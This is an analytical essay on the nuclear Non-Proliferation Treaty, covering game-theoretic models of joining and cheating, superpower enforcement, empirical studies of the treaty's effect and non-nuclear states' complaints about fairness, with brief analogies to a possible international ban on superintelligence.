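In Verdier's model, the nuclear powers can change the outcome with a reward for joining the treaty (a), a penalty for staying out (d), and a penalty for joining and then cheating (s). In the NPT, according to Verdier, the reward was access to nuclear technology, outsiders risked losing access to nuclear fuel and equipment, and cheats risked referral to the UN Security Council. Verdier bases the reward on Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions. Since little came of that article, the fuel and reactors that members could buy for ordinary peaceful use must have mattered more.

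A state that joins and complies gives up z − c. In return it receives a and avoids d. It will join if

a ≥ z − c − d.

Once inside, it could still build a bomb in secret. Let q be the chance that nobody detects this. An undetected cheat keeps both the weapon and the reward. A detected one forfeits the reward and suffers s as well. Cheating therefore costs (1 − q)(a + s) on average, and a state will comply if this is at least as large as what it gains by arming. Rearranged, the condition is

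s ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − a.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that weapons cost 2, the penalty for staying out is 1, and a cheat has a one-in-four chance of escaping detection. The table gives the smallest reward and cheating penalty that would suffice for a mild rivalry and an intense one. The last column gives the cheating penalty needed if inspections get worse and the chance of escape rises to one in two.

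| Rivalry (z) | Reward needed (a) | Penalty needed if q = 0.25 (s) | Penalty needed if q = 0.5 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | about 1.7 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | about 3.7 | 9 |

The state in the intense rivalry needs seven times the reward that the other state needs. Poor inspections raise the necessary penalty by more than 5 for the state in the intense rivalry and by about 1.3 for the other.

Less obviously, a harsher penalty for staying out requires a harsher penalty for cheating. If d rises from 1 to 3, the state with z = 10 will join for a reward of 5 instead of 7, but deterring it from cheating now takes a penalty of about 5.7. Verdier's explanation is that tough treatment of outsiders brings in reluctant members, who are more tempted to cheat. Based on the formula, another, simpler reason may be that a state with a smaller reward has less to forfeit by cheating.

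### One treaty, some private deals and a few outsiders

A treaty gives every member the same reward, so it has to offer enough to persuade the most reluctant state it is meant to attract. Other members then get more than they would have settled for. Separate deals avoid this waste, but somebody has to negotiate each one.

The same invented numbers show how the nuclear powers might choose between one treaty and separate deals. Three states with rivalries of 4, 5 and 6 need rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A single treaty would have to give each of them 3, or 9 altogether, while separate deals would give them only 6. But if each negotiation adds 2 to the nuclear powers' burden, the total is 11 for the treaty and 12 for the three separate deals.

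The fourth state has a rivalry of 10 and needs a reward of 7. Offering 7 to all four states would cost 30, including one negotiation. Keeping the treaty's reward at 3 and giving the fourth state another 4 in a side deal costs 20. A fifth state, with a rivalry of 20, would need 17, plus the cost of a negotiation. If the nuclear powers value its abstention at only 15, they will leave it out and penalise it. The model thus predicts that the treaty will be enough for states with little at stake, that those with more at stake will get side deals, and that those with the most will be excluded.

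The treaty was enough for some states, such as Mexico, which was at peace with its neighbours and gained access to American fuel for research reactors by joining. Verdier puts Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco in the same position and thinks such countries would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less. Mexico's diplomats had nevertheless bargained hard for the articles on peaceful nuclear energy. Sweden could have built a bomb but also joined without a side deal. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden had no wish to build one but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired nuclear weapons.

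The treaty alone was not enough to restrain South Korea. When South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, the United States threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for an American reactor under construction there. It also promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea gave up the plant. Something similar happened in Taiwan in 1975–76. The United States had leverage in both places because it already protected them, so a government that defied it would have risked losing that protection as well as part of its electricity supply.

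Verdier also counts the NATO allies and most of the Soviet bloc among the states that abstained in exchange for protection. It is hard to know how much the promise itself contributed. The historian Hal Brands, reviewing related work in Maddux and Macdonald, wondered whether front-line states such as West Germany and South Korea were reassured by the formal guarantee or by the American forces stationed there. Bell (2023) points out that an alliance may make an ally less interested in nuclear weapons but also give the adversaries it threatens a stronger reason to want them.

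A security guarantee can also lapse. Verdier argues that the Soviet Union's assurances lost credibility in the late 1980s, that Russia withdrew them in 1991, and that North Korea, Iraq and Iran then accelerated their nuclear programmes. This does not fit Iraq well, because by Verdier's own account Saddam Hussein set up his secret weapons programme after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower.

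India and Pakistan remained outside the treaty. India would join only if the nuclear powers disarmed, and Verdier argues that they refused because a state that is seriously disarming cannot credibly promise to defend others with nuclear weapons. To win over India, the United States would have had to weaken the protection it offered its allies, some of which might then have reconsidered their own membership. If Verdier is right, the disarmament that the treaty promised to everyone conflicted with the side deals that kept some of its most capable members from building bombs.

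The penalty for staying out was weaker in practice than in the model. The superpowers did close a loophole in the treaty that let them sell fuel to an outsider that accepted inspections of only particular plants. They began to insist on inspections of all its nuclear facilities, as for members. But after the Shah of Iran fell and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States decided it needed friends in the region. President Jimmy Carter's administration exempted India from sanctions. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Ronald Reagan's administration gave Pakistan full military aid, which continued under George H. W. Bush until 1990.

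### What the model leaves out

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player and does not model how they came to agree. That assumption would fit an AI ban badly if the exempt states were racing each other. Verdier discusses disarmament mainly in a footnote, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept their promise and that this caused trouble at every review conference. The model is therefore better at explaining who joined than why so many members were unhappy.

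Another simplification is that each state has only one rival, and both receive the same offer. India had two rivals, Pakistan and China, and the treaty allowed China to keep its nuclear weapons.

Governments cared whether their rivals would also give up the bomb. Erlander said openly that Sweden was watching West Germany, and when governments set out their conditions in 1962, most wanted their neighbours to make the same promise. The payoffs don't capture this concern. Arming always improves a state's position by z − c, so the reward it needs is the same whether or not its rival gives up the bomb. The treaty was valuable to these governments because it also bound others, but that benefit depended on someone making sure the others kept their word.

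### Why the superpowers could afford to coerce

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) tries to explain who did this and why it was possible. It also uses a game-theoretic model, but one with two superpowers that may or may not cooperate.

Stopping a determined state from getting the bomb has serious downsides. Sanctions reduce trade, threats can lead to war, and pressure on an ally can damage the alliance. No superpower could have done this to fifty countries at once. According to Coe and Vaynman, none had to, because most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to go without the bomb in such a world. Only a few wanted it regardless and had to be coerced.

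The willing majority in turn relied on the coercion. A government that renounced nuclear weapons wanted some assurance that its rivals would not get them. If the superpowers had let one country in a region build them, its neighbours would have had reason to reconsider, and the superpowers would have had more states to coerce. On this argument, the regime looked stable while only a few states tested it, but it could unravel quite fast if enforcement failed in enough places.

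Neither superpower could easily stop the spread of nuclear weapons alone. If Washington had pressured a friendly government while Moscow offered it reactors or protection, the United States would have lost a friend without stopping it from building a bomb. Both superpowers therefore had to refrain from making such offers. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

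They date the change to the 1960s. Before then, each superpower saw advantages in helping some of its client states get nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired their own, or came close to it, and became much more difficult allies. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were a problem and became willing to commit resources to enforcement.

To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. The data supported their predictions, and they concluded that the regime had substantially reduced proliferation. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who discusses their article in Maddux and Macdonald, writes that they offer abundant evidence that the superpowers responded to suspicious nuclear activity, put pressure on reluctant states and avoided helping countries that wanted the bomb.

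Nuti does not dispute that this collusion took place, but doubts that it was consistent. India's criticism of the treaty annoyed the Soviet Union in 1967 and 1968, because Moscow feared it would encourage West Germany to resist as well. But when India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to contain China. Nuti takes this example from the historian Balazs Szalontai, who also quotes a Soviet diplomat as saying that Indian or Pakistani nuclear weapons would not cause serious international tension.

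American policy was similarly uneven. The United States tried to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. When this failed, it asked each of them not to test the weapons or declare them openly. The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, whose work Maddux and Macdonald also cover, see these arrangements as a form of non-proliferation policy, because an open test might have led neighbours to arm. Nuti thinks that the United States accepted them because it had more urgent Cold War priorities. Both views are probably partly right. An undeclared bomb did less damage to the treaty than a declared one, but the United States might well have imposed heavier sanctions on a less useful partner.

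The end of the Cold War is a bigger problem for a theory about two superpowers. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined the treaty afterwards, as CSIS points out, and the members made it permanent in 1995, when only one superpower was left. Collusion cannot fully explain this. The theory's basic logic may still apply to the 1990s, because a state under American pressure could no longer expect much help from Moscow.

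### Who joined, and when

Verdier tested his model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT. The main calculation left out the five nuclear-weapon states and covered 157 other countries, 151 of which had ratified by 2002. He used it to estimate how various conditions affected the rate at which countries outside the treaty joined it.

Countries in an enduring rivalry (at least six militarised disputes with the same opponent over twenty years) joined the treaty at a rate 41% lower than otherwise similar countries. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71%. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, took longer to join. American aid made little difference. A country was no more likely to join when many others already had, which counts against the idea that peer pressure drove membership.

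These results agree with the model, with one large exception. Countries in the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American states, joined at a rate 57% lower than others, even though the pact gave them a guarantee. This hid the pattern elsewhere in Verdier's first calculation, which found no statistically significant effect for either rivalries or guarantees. Both became significant only after he treated the Rio Pact separately. He had no ready explanation for Latin America beyond a "love-hate relation" with the United States. The finding on guarantees therefore depends on setting aside Latin America, where they did not work as predicted.

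The data also allowed a test of what happens when the nuclear powers and their suppliers stop cooperating. After India's 1974 explosion, countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales, but they soon split over how strict to be. The United States, Canada and Australia, which had most of the uranium, wanted tight rules. France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build enrichment and reprocessing plants for customers abroad. The group did not meet for thirteen years, and its list of controlled equipment went out of date.

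Between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the NPT at about half the rate of the years before and after. In that period Brazil and Argentina, which had not joined, began weapons programmes, and South Africa, also a non-member, completed a bomb. Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea began to break the treaty's rules while they were members. In 1992 nuclear suppliers agreed on much stricter export controls, and over the following years many holdouts joined.

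Verdier attributes the revival to the restored controls. But the end of the Cold War also settled several regional conflicts in the 1990s. When testing the slow years, Verdier removed the separate variable for the period after 1991, so the result doesn't show whether 1977–91 was unusually bad or the 1990s unusually good. Better export controls may have helped, but countries such as South Africa had other reasons to change course.

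### Did the treaty itself restrain anyone?

Ratification shows that a state was willing to make a promise, but not that the promise changed what the state did. Sceptics argue that it rarely did. In their view, countries joined because they had no plans to build nuclear weapons, so the treaty only separated states that were not interested in the weapons from those that were.

Quantitative studies have not settled whether the NPT itself reduced proliferation. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 such studies, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Six found that NPT membership was associated with less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

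Limited data make the question harder to answer. Governments hide weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when it started or ended. And so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two cases can change a study's result.

A more basic problem, which better data would not solve, is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose one government never wanted nuclear weapons and signed to get reactor fuel. Another was planning a bomb, signed under pressure from an ally, and was then obstructed by inspectors. The treaty restrained only the second government, but both appear in the data as members without weapons. Asking governments what they intend would not help, because one that wants the bomb will deny it. A country may also join under leaders who mean it and later have leaders who regret joining but do not dare to expel the inspectors.

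Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which covers 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to be a member in a given year, based on its circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. CSIS reports that, among the matched cases, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If these chances stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb in that time, compared with roughly 11% of the members.

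This large difference is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself restrained states, though the researchers could correct only for the factors they could measure that made a country likely to join. If governments that secretly wanted weapons tended to stay out, and the data didn't reveal their wishes, some of the gap reflects those wishes rather than the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS accepts this but warns that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that no realistic experiment or data could answer. Nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it.

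Even if the correction were perfect, comparing members with outsiders would miss any restraint the treaty placed on countries that never signed it. The treaty might have restrained them because export controls make a bomb harder to build outside the treaty too, and because an outsider has less to fear from neighbours that have joined.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as part of the regime. In a 2007 study, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that security guarantees made a difference but that proliferation did not fall as total membership grew. They doubted that treaties could transform the behaviour of states in general. Verdier objected that the guarantees were one of the regime's main instruments, so their success could not be evidence against it. If the guarantees accounted for most of the regime's effect, a new ban that copied the treaty's text without them would achieve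 much less.

Individual cases can also show how membership made a difference, and inspections are the clearest example. IAEA reports from 2003 onwards described in detail an Iranian programme that outsiders had known little about, and the agency's inspectors also helped to expose North Korea's. CSIS notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test.

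Inspections also failed in Iraq, where a secret programme that employed seven thousand people stayed hidden from Western inspectors for nearly a decade. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators learned that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Until then, IAEA inspectors had mostly checked the sites that governments declared. They now began to look for undeclared sites as well, and a 1997 agreement called the Additional Protocol gave them more access in countries that accepted it, of which there were 133 by 2021. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the agency had still largely missed.

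In terms of Verdier's model, these reforms reduced q, the chance of getting away with cheating. But detection only helps if someone responds to it, and the treaty leaves the response to governments. Sceptics conclude that the treaty won't restrain states when their national security is at stake. CSIS replies that governments learn from inspections when and where to apply sanctions or force. The treaty also gives other states legal grounds to object. It probably did restrain some states, though nobody can say how many would have built a bomb without it.

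### When the great powers stop cooperating

Enforcement works best when the major powers act together. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026), a policy brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, explains that joint sanctions do more damage because the target cannot turn to another market. Offers of technology or protection are also more attractive when several powers back them. For years after the Cold War, Russia and China supported this approach. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and it supported UN sanctions against North Korea. China's cooperation was essential for pressuring North Korea, whose government it did not want to collapse.

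Much of this cooperation has ended. The brief traces the decline to 2018, when the United States abandoned the 2015 Iran agreement, and says that Russian support largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia now buys weapons from Iran and North Korea for that war and shares technology with them. China has called for sanctions relief for North Korea since 2018, and its oil imports from Iran have more than doubled since before 2020. Russia and China both resist stricter inspection requirements and object to the IAEA's use of information supplied by other states. The brief also reports a common argument that the American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, like the withdrawal from the Iran agreement, made Moscow and Beijing less willing to trust Washington as a partner.

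In the earlier example, the state with a rivalry of 10 joined for a reward of 7 when the penalty for staying out was 1. If another great power sells the state whatever the others withhold, that penalty falls to zero. The state then does better to leave, because the reward of 7 is less than the 8 it would gain by arming. If a friendly veto in the Security Council reduces the penalty for cheating to less than about 3.7, the state does better to stay in the treaty and build a bomb secretly.

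Countries like Mexico would not be much affected, because they had little reason to want the weapons. The danger is greatest for countries that abstained in return for protection, and that protection is also in dispute. In July 2024 a Chinese research institute published a report accusing the United States and NATO of violating the NPT by keeping American nuclear weapons in allied countries. Pacific Forum (2025) describes the report as part of a wider Chinese campaign against American security guarantees. It argues that negotiators worded the treaty to permit such arrangements, and that they help prevent proliferation. China disputes that reading of the treaty. If its campaign weakened the guarantees, some protected states would have a stronger reason to build their own bombs.

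Cooperation also becomes harder as the number of major powers grows. Gibbons (2021) gives the example of the five nuclear-weapon states, which had been meeting regularly for 11 years to discuss the NPT. They agreed in principle that proliferation was bad but did little to repair the treaty's weaknesses. *Durable Institution Under Fire* likewise argues that the regime did well under two superpowers, and later under one, because these conditions helped sustain enforcement, wide membership, adaptability and some sense of fairness.

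A few unpunished violations could have lasting effects. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, argues that governments decide whether to obey an institution partly by looking at how well others have obeyed it. If so, compliance can get worse even when the rules don't change. Kaplow also thinks an institution can survive for a long time with low compliance, so the NPT might keep nearly all its members and still restrain them less.

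The record gives some reason to expect the regime to decline slowly rather than collapse suddenly. When the suppliers fell out after 1977, fewer countries joined the treaty and more members cheated, but none left. Great powers can also cooperate despite their rivalry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on proliferation throughout much of the Cold War. The Quincy Institute thinks that Russia and China still have a selfish reason to do the same. If American security guarantees fail, several technically advanced countries near their borders could build nuclear weapons that neither Washington nor any other outside power would control. The Soviet Union wanted the NPT for much the same reason, because it feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

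## What did the states without weapons object to, and what did they do about it?

Most non-nuclear-weapon states want the NPT to last because it restrains their neighbours, but many of them have criticised it since before it took effect. In 1968 Argentina's UN ambassador called it the "disarmament of the disarmed" (Kjølv Egeland, *The Road to Prohibition*, 2017).

The complaints concern status, disarmament and procedure. Diplomats often raise them in the same speech, but the complaints call for different remedies. A state that resents its status might be content to become a recognised nuclear power, but a state that wants disarmament would see that as a step backwards. The nuclear-weapon states could settle some of the procedural complaints without giving up any warheads.

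### A permanently lower rank

The complaint about status is best known as "nuclear apartheid". *Law as discursive resource* (Hamidi, 2019) traces the term to V. C. Trivedi, who represented India in the Geneva negotiations. Trivedi said that countries with civil nuclear programmes "can tolerate a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. He objected to restrictions on peaceful technology, above all on peaceful nuclear explosions. The comparison with South Africa suited a non-aligned country, because the Bandung conference of Asian and African states in 1955 had condemned both racial discrimination and nuclear weapons.

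India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Shortly afterwards Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". In it he attacked the inequality in weapons that Trivedi had said such countries could tolerate.

This complaint rests on the principle that sovereign states are legally equal and have the same right to defend themselves. The NPT reserves the most powerful means of defence for five states because they tested it before a certain date. Those five were already the strongest. Egeland calculates that in 2016 they had more than 97% of the world's nuclear warheads, all the permanent seats on the Security Council and about half of global economic output. The political scientist Harald Müller (2008), in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice"), writes that many formerly colonised countries see the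 nuclear order as a continuation of Western imperial rule.

Hamidi doubts that the governments that complain of "nuclear apartheid" want equality. Pakistan cites nuclear apartheid as its reason for staying outside the treaty, but it wants recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and India sought the same from the United States. If both succeeded, seven states would have that status instead of five, and the others would be no better off. Hamidi concludes that the phrase is about status and legitimacy rather than justice. That is persuasive for India and Pakistan but less so for South Africa, which dismantled its own bombs before it joined the treaty. Its delegates denounced "nuclear apartheid" at conferences in 2014 and 2015 to argue that nobody should have nuclear weapons.

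Hamidi also shows that non-nuclear states did not always see their position as humiliating. In the Geneva talks, Poland spoke of a "non-nuclear club" and denied that membership would be discriminatory. Brazil and Sweden called themselves "non-nuclear powers". States could take pride in forgoing nuclear weapons, at least while doing so looked like a step towards a disarmed world.

### The unmet duty to disarm

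The second complaint is that non-nuclear states kept their side of a bargain and the nuclear-weapon states did not. Egypt's ambassador Hisham Badr said that countries in the Middle East felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

The nuclear-weapon states can reply that the world's arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths, from roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This is mostly because the United States and Russia made deep cuts around the end of the Cold War.

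But Egeland points out that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. The United States and Russia made their cuts alone or in agreements with each other, so the non-nuclear states could not hold them to the reductions. The last of these agreements, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, noted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) that the two countries' strategic arsenals have no binding limits for the first time since 1972.

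Rahman also said that the global stockpile is likely to grow. China is the clearest case. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had at least 600 warheads in January 2025 and had been adding about 100 a year. The other nuclear-weapon states are renewing their arsenals. Nina Tannenwald (2013) observes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the Obama administration committed to an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal when it ratified New START. Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to give them up. Müller notes that neither country can name a specific threat that its weapons are meant to deter. Both cite an uncertain future instead, a reason that Tonga or Botswana could also give.

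The nuclear-weapon states reply that cheating by countries such as Iran and North Korea is the real danger, and that they cannot disarm until somebody solves it. They can argue this because Article VI sets no deadline. The complaint from states without weapons was weakest in the early 1990s, when arsenals were falling fast. The end of New START and the growth of China's arsenal have made it considerably stronger.

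### Who inspects and who judges

The third complaint is that the five nuclear-weapon states are monitored less than the other members. Inspections are compulsory only for non-nuclear states. The five accept some voluntarily, but Tannenwald says inspectors see only a tiny fraction of their facilities. No institution monitors disarmament by the five as the IAEA monitors the other members. Non-nuclear states have regularly proposed creating one, but the nuclear-weapon states have rejected the idea.

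Müller adds that the five are also the Security Council's permanent members, so states that have neglected their own duty under Article VI decide on sanctions against others for breaking Articles II and III. Honest members have had to accept more and more obligations because a few others cheated. Inspections can now extend to parts of a country's engineering industry, and its imports of nuclear technology need stricter licences. Later proposals to limit who may make nuclear fuel, and an exemption from trade rules for India, added to the resentment.

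Some of this inequality has a practical reason, since there is little point in checking for secret bomb-making in a country that is allowed to have bombs. The lack of an international body to monitor disarmament is harder to defend, because the nuclear-weapon states could report their warheads and dismantlement to such a body even if they disagreed about how fast to disarm.

### Does unfairness weaken the treaty?

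Christopher Ford, formerly George W. Bush's special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, argues in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011) that critics who call the treaty unfair are asking the wrong question. He observes that states have always tried to keep useful weapons from their rivals. The Byzantine emperors guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an early incendiary weapon, and he knows of no sign that their enemies, who wanted the weapon too, called this unfair.

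Ford thinks the power of nuclear weapons, which might seem to make them a special case, undermines the complaint about inequality. No earlier weapon could have destroyed humanity, so preventing a catastrophe matters most, and an unequal arrangement that prevents one is "a perfectly good solution". Letting more countries have the bomb would be fairer but more dangerous. He accepts that there may be a moral case against anyone having nuclear weapons, but says it rests on the danger they pose and has little to do with who has them. It follows that non-proliferation would be justified even if the nuclear-weapon states never disarmed.

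Ford also sees a contradiction in the critics' position. Many of them say that nuclear weapons are useless and could safely be abolished, but if so, a state without them is missing nothing. If the weapons are useful, the critics' complaint makes more sense, but the states that have them will be harder to persuade to disarm.

This is a strong argument against spreading nuclear weapons for the sake of equality. It is weaker as an answer to states that complain about disarmament, because Ford's essay does not discuss Article VI. A state can believe that the treaty makes everyone safer and still object that others have broken a promise they made to get its signature. Ford's point about usefulness also overlooks status, since a weapon with little military use may still bring its owner influence.

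Tannenwald asks whether a treaty that many members consider unfair can last and work well. She thinks states will accept unequal rules if there is a principled reason for them. For the NPT, the reason was that five states could keep their weapons for a while in return for working to eliminate them. She writes that the end of the inequality "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent". Non-nuclear states increasingly believe that the treaty now serves to preserve the nuclear order rather than change it, and as that belief spreads, they feel less obliged to help.

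She expects this to show first in states' refusal to accept tougher inspections, stricter conditions for leaving the treaty or international control of fuel production. They also show less interest in confronting Iran or North Korea, which is what Washington wants most from them. At a preparatory meeting in 2013, Brazil's delegate said that the parties should reject measures that would widen the imbalance between the two classes of states.

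Tannenwald thinks these complaints are sincere, because many of the governments making them have no interest in a bomb. She acknowledges that the treaty had survived decades of similar complaints, and that some states may refuse new obligations for security or economic reasons. She is responding to the view that such complaints are just "a cynical rationalization" for acquiring a bomb, a phrase she takes from Ford. Ford actually wrote that unfairness arguments could reflect either genuine resentment or cynicism, and that they would affect diplomacy in both cases. The two therefore disagree more about the ethics than the politics. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear-weapon states should respond to the resentment by disarming, while Ford thinks it should not distract them from keeping the number of nuclear powers small.

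### Fights at the review conferences

Non-nuclear states can express their anger most easily at the review conferences, where a single country can prevent agreement on a final document. In 2000 all the parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, accepted thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. According to Müller, by the next conference, in 2005, the United States was saying that a different administration had made that commitment, and France that it should never have agreed. Russia and China excused their inaction by pointing to America's withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences.

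American allies reluctantly accepted this. The non-aligned states refused to approve any improvement to the non-proliferation rules and publicly showed solidarity with Iran, although Iran's nuclear activities worried many of them too. The conference ended without a substantive agreement.

The parties agreed on an action plan in 2010, after the United States and Egypt settled on a conference about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. When that conference did not take place on time, Egypt's delegation walked out of the 2013 preparatory meeting. Badr said his country could not keep attending meetings whose decisions nobody carried out. Egypt remained a party to the treaty.

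Some conferences failed for reasons other than protest by the states without weapons. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft document because of its provisions on the Middle East. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied, and in 2026 the main obstacle was a dispute about Iran. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how much the states without weapons resent the treaty.

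### The World Court's opinion of 1996

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Non-aligned states had promoted the request, and the nuclear powers had tried to stop it. Egeland finds that this pressure made the request's supporters more determined.

In its July 1996 opinion, the Court held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this was also true in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote settled it.

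The Court's judges agreed unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. This goes further than the text of Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. On a narrow reading of that text, a state could comply by talking for decades without result, but that would be harder to defend under the Court's reading.

The opinion gave non-nuclear states a legal argument they have used ever since, but advisory opinions are not binding, and the nuclear-weapon states did not change their policies. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate, but the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds.

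### New forums and the treaty of 2017

Egeland asks why diplomats kept creating new disarmament institutions when the existing ones had produced so little. Most of the new ones appeared in three bursts, each after non-nuclear states had lost faith in the nuclear-weapon states' promises.

| Period | What had gone wrong | What the non-nuclear states obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–78 | A disappointing first review conference | A special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament and reform of the UN's disarmament bodies |
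| 1991–99 | A failed review conference in 1990 and no ban on nuclear tests | The World Court's opinion, a test-ban treaty and a stronger NPT review process |
| 2013–17 | Modernisation of arsenals and little action on the 2010 plan | Conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, UN working groups and a treaty prohibiting the weapons |

According to Egeland, the non-nuclear states wanted recognition as equals more than they wanted any particular result. Openly admitting that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states was permanent would have meant accepting that they were inferior. New forums let them avoid this admission by giving them a part in nuclear politics and an impression of progress. Their protests made the unequal order easier to bear and so helped to preserve it. In 1975 Thomas Halsted, the director of the Arms Control Association, warned that the NPT might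 well collapse unless the nuclear-weapon states moved decisively towards disarmament. The treaty survived even though they did not do so.

Unlike Tannenwald's, this explanation accounts for how the treaty lasted so long while its members complained. But it is difficult to test, because non-nuclear states also had practical reasons to stay, and the treaty might have survived without any new forums. The part about recognition has better support. Nearly all the diplomats and campaigners Egeland interviewed said that the humanitarian conferences appealed to non-nuclear states because they gave those states a voice. In 2015, the Costa Rican diplomat Maritza Chan said, "Democracy has come to nuclear disarmament."

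The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use the weapons, and it exempts no state. Its supporters negotiated it under rules that allowed decisions by majority vote, so a few objectors could not block it. All the nuclear-armed states and most of their allies boycotted the talks. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. The Netherlands, which hosts American nuclear weapons, voted against it, and Singapore abstained.

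The treaty entered into force in 2021 and now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the other main states outside it as the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, all of which rely on American nuclear protection. The treaty has not removed any warheads, because it cannot bind states that have not consented to it.

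The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and expressed alarm at the modernisation of arsenals, as Jiji Press (2026) reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. The parties also agreed to set up a mechanism for helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The conference adopted its documents by consensus, which NPT review conferences have not done since 2010, but the nuclear-armed states did not attend.

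Attention to the NPT appeared to grow during the prohibition talks, although sceptics had warned before 2017 that the new treaty would draw attention away from the NPT. An NPT preparatory meeting held between two rounds of the talks attracted 742 delegates from 114 states, compared with 632 from 109 at the equivalent meeting five years earlier. States can join the prohibition treaty without leaving the NPT, and its supporters have generally stayed in both.

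### What the resentment changed

There is little evidence that resentment threatens the NPT's membership. No state has left because of its inferior status or because the nuclear-weapon states failed to disarm. North Korea withdrew during a confrontation with the United States over its nuclear programme, and Iran's parliament is discussing withdrawal after military attacks. In 2008 Müller predicted that if the nuclear-weapon states continued to neglect disarmament, nobody could permanently stop countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Egypt from following India, Pakistan and Israel. Eighteen years later, none of them has built a bomb. Müller expected the erosion to be slow, so he may yet prove right, but so far he has overestimated how much unfairness matters to governments deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

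Resentment has clearly changed what diplomats say, and it has produced the prohibition treaty, which rejects the NPT's division of states into two classes. It has had much less effect on the states that possess or rely on nuclear weapons. Egeland expected strong pressure on American allies such as Norway, the Netherlands and Japan to join the prohibition treaty, but they have still not joined.

The strongest argument that unfairness has practical consequences is that it can lead states to reject new rules. A state that leaves the NPT risks sanctions and may lose the benefit of its neighbours' restraint. Refusing a stricter inspection agreement carries much less risk, and the treaty's critics did refuse one at the 2005 conference. This would be a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence that relied on repeatedly lowering a compute threshold. States that had accepted the original ban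 might refuse each reduction if they thought the exempt project had broken its own promises.

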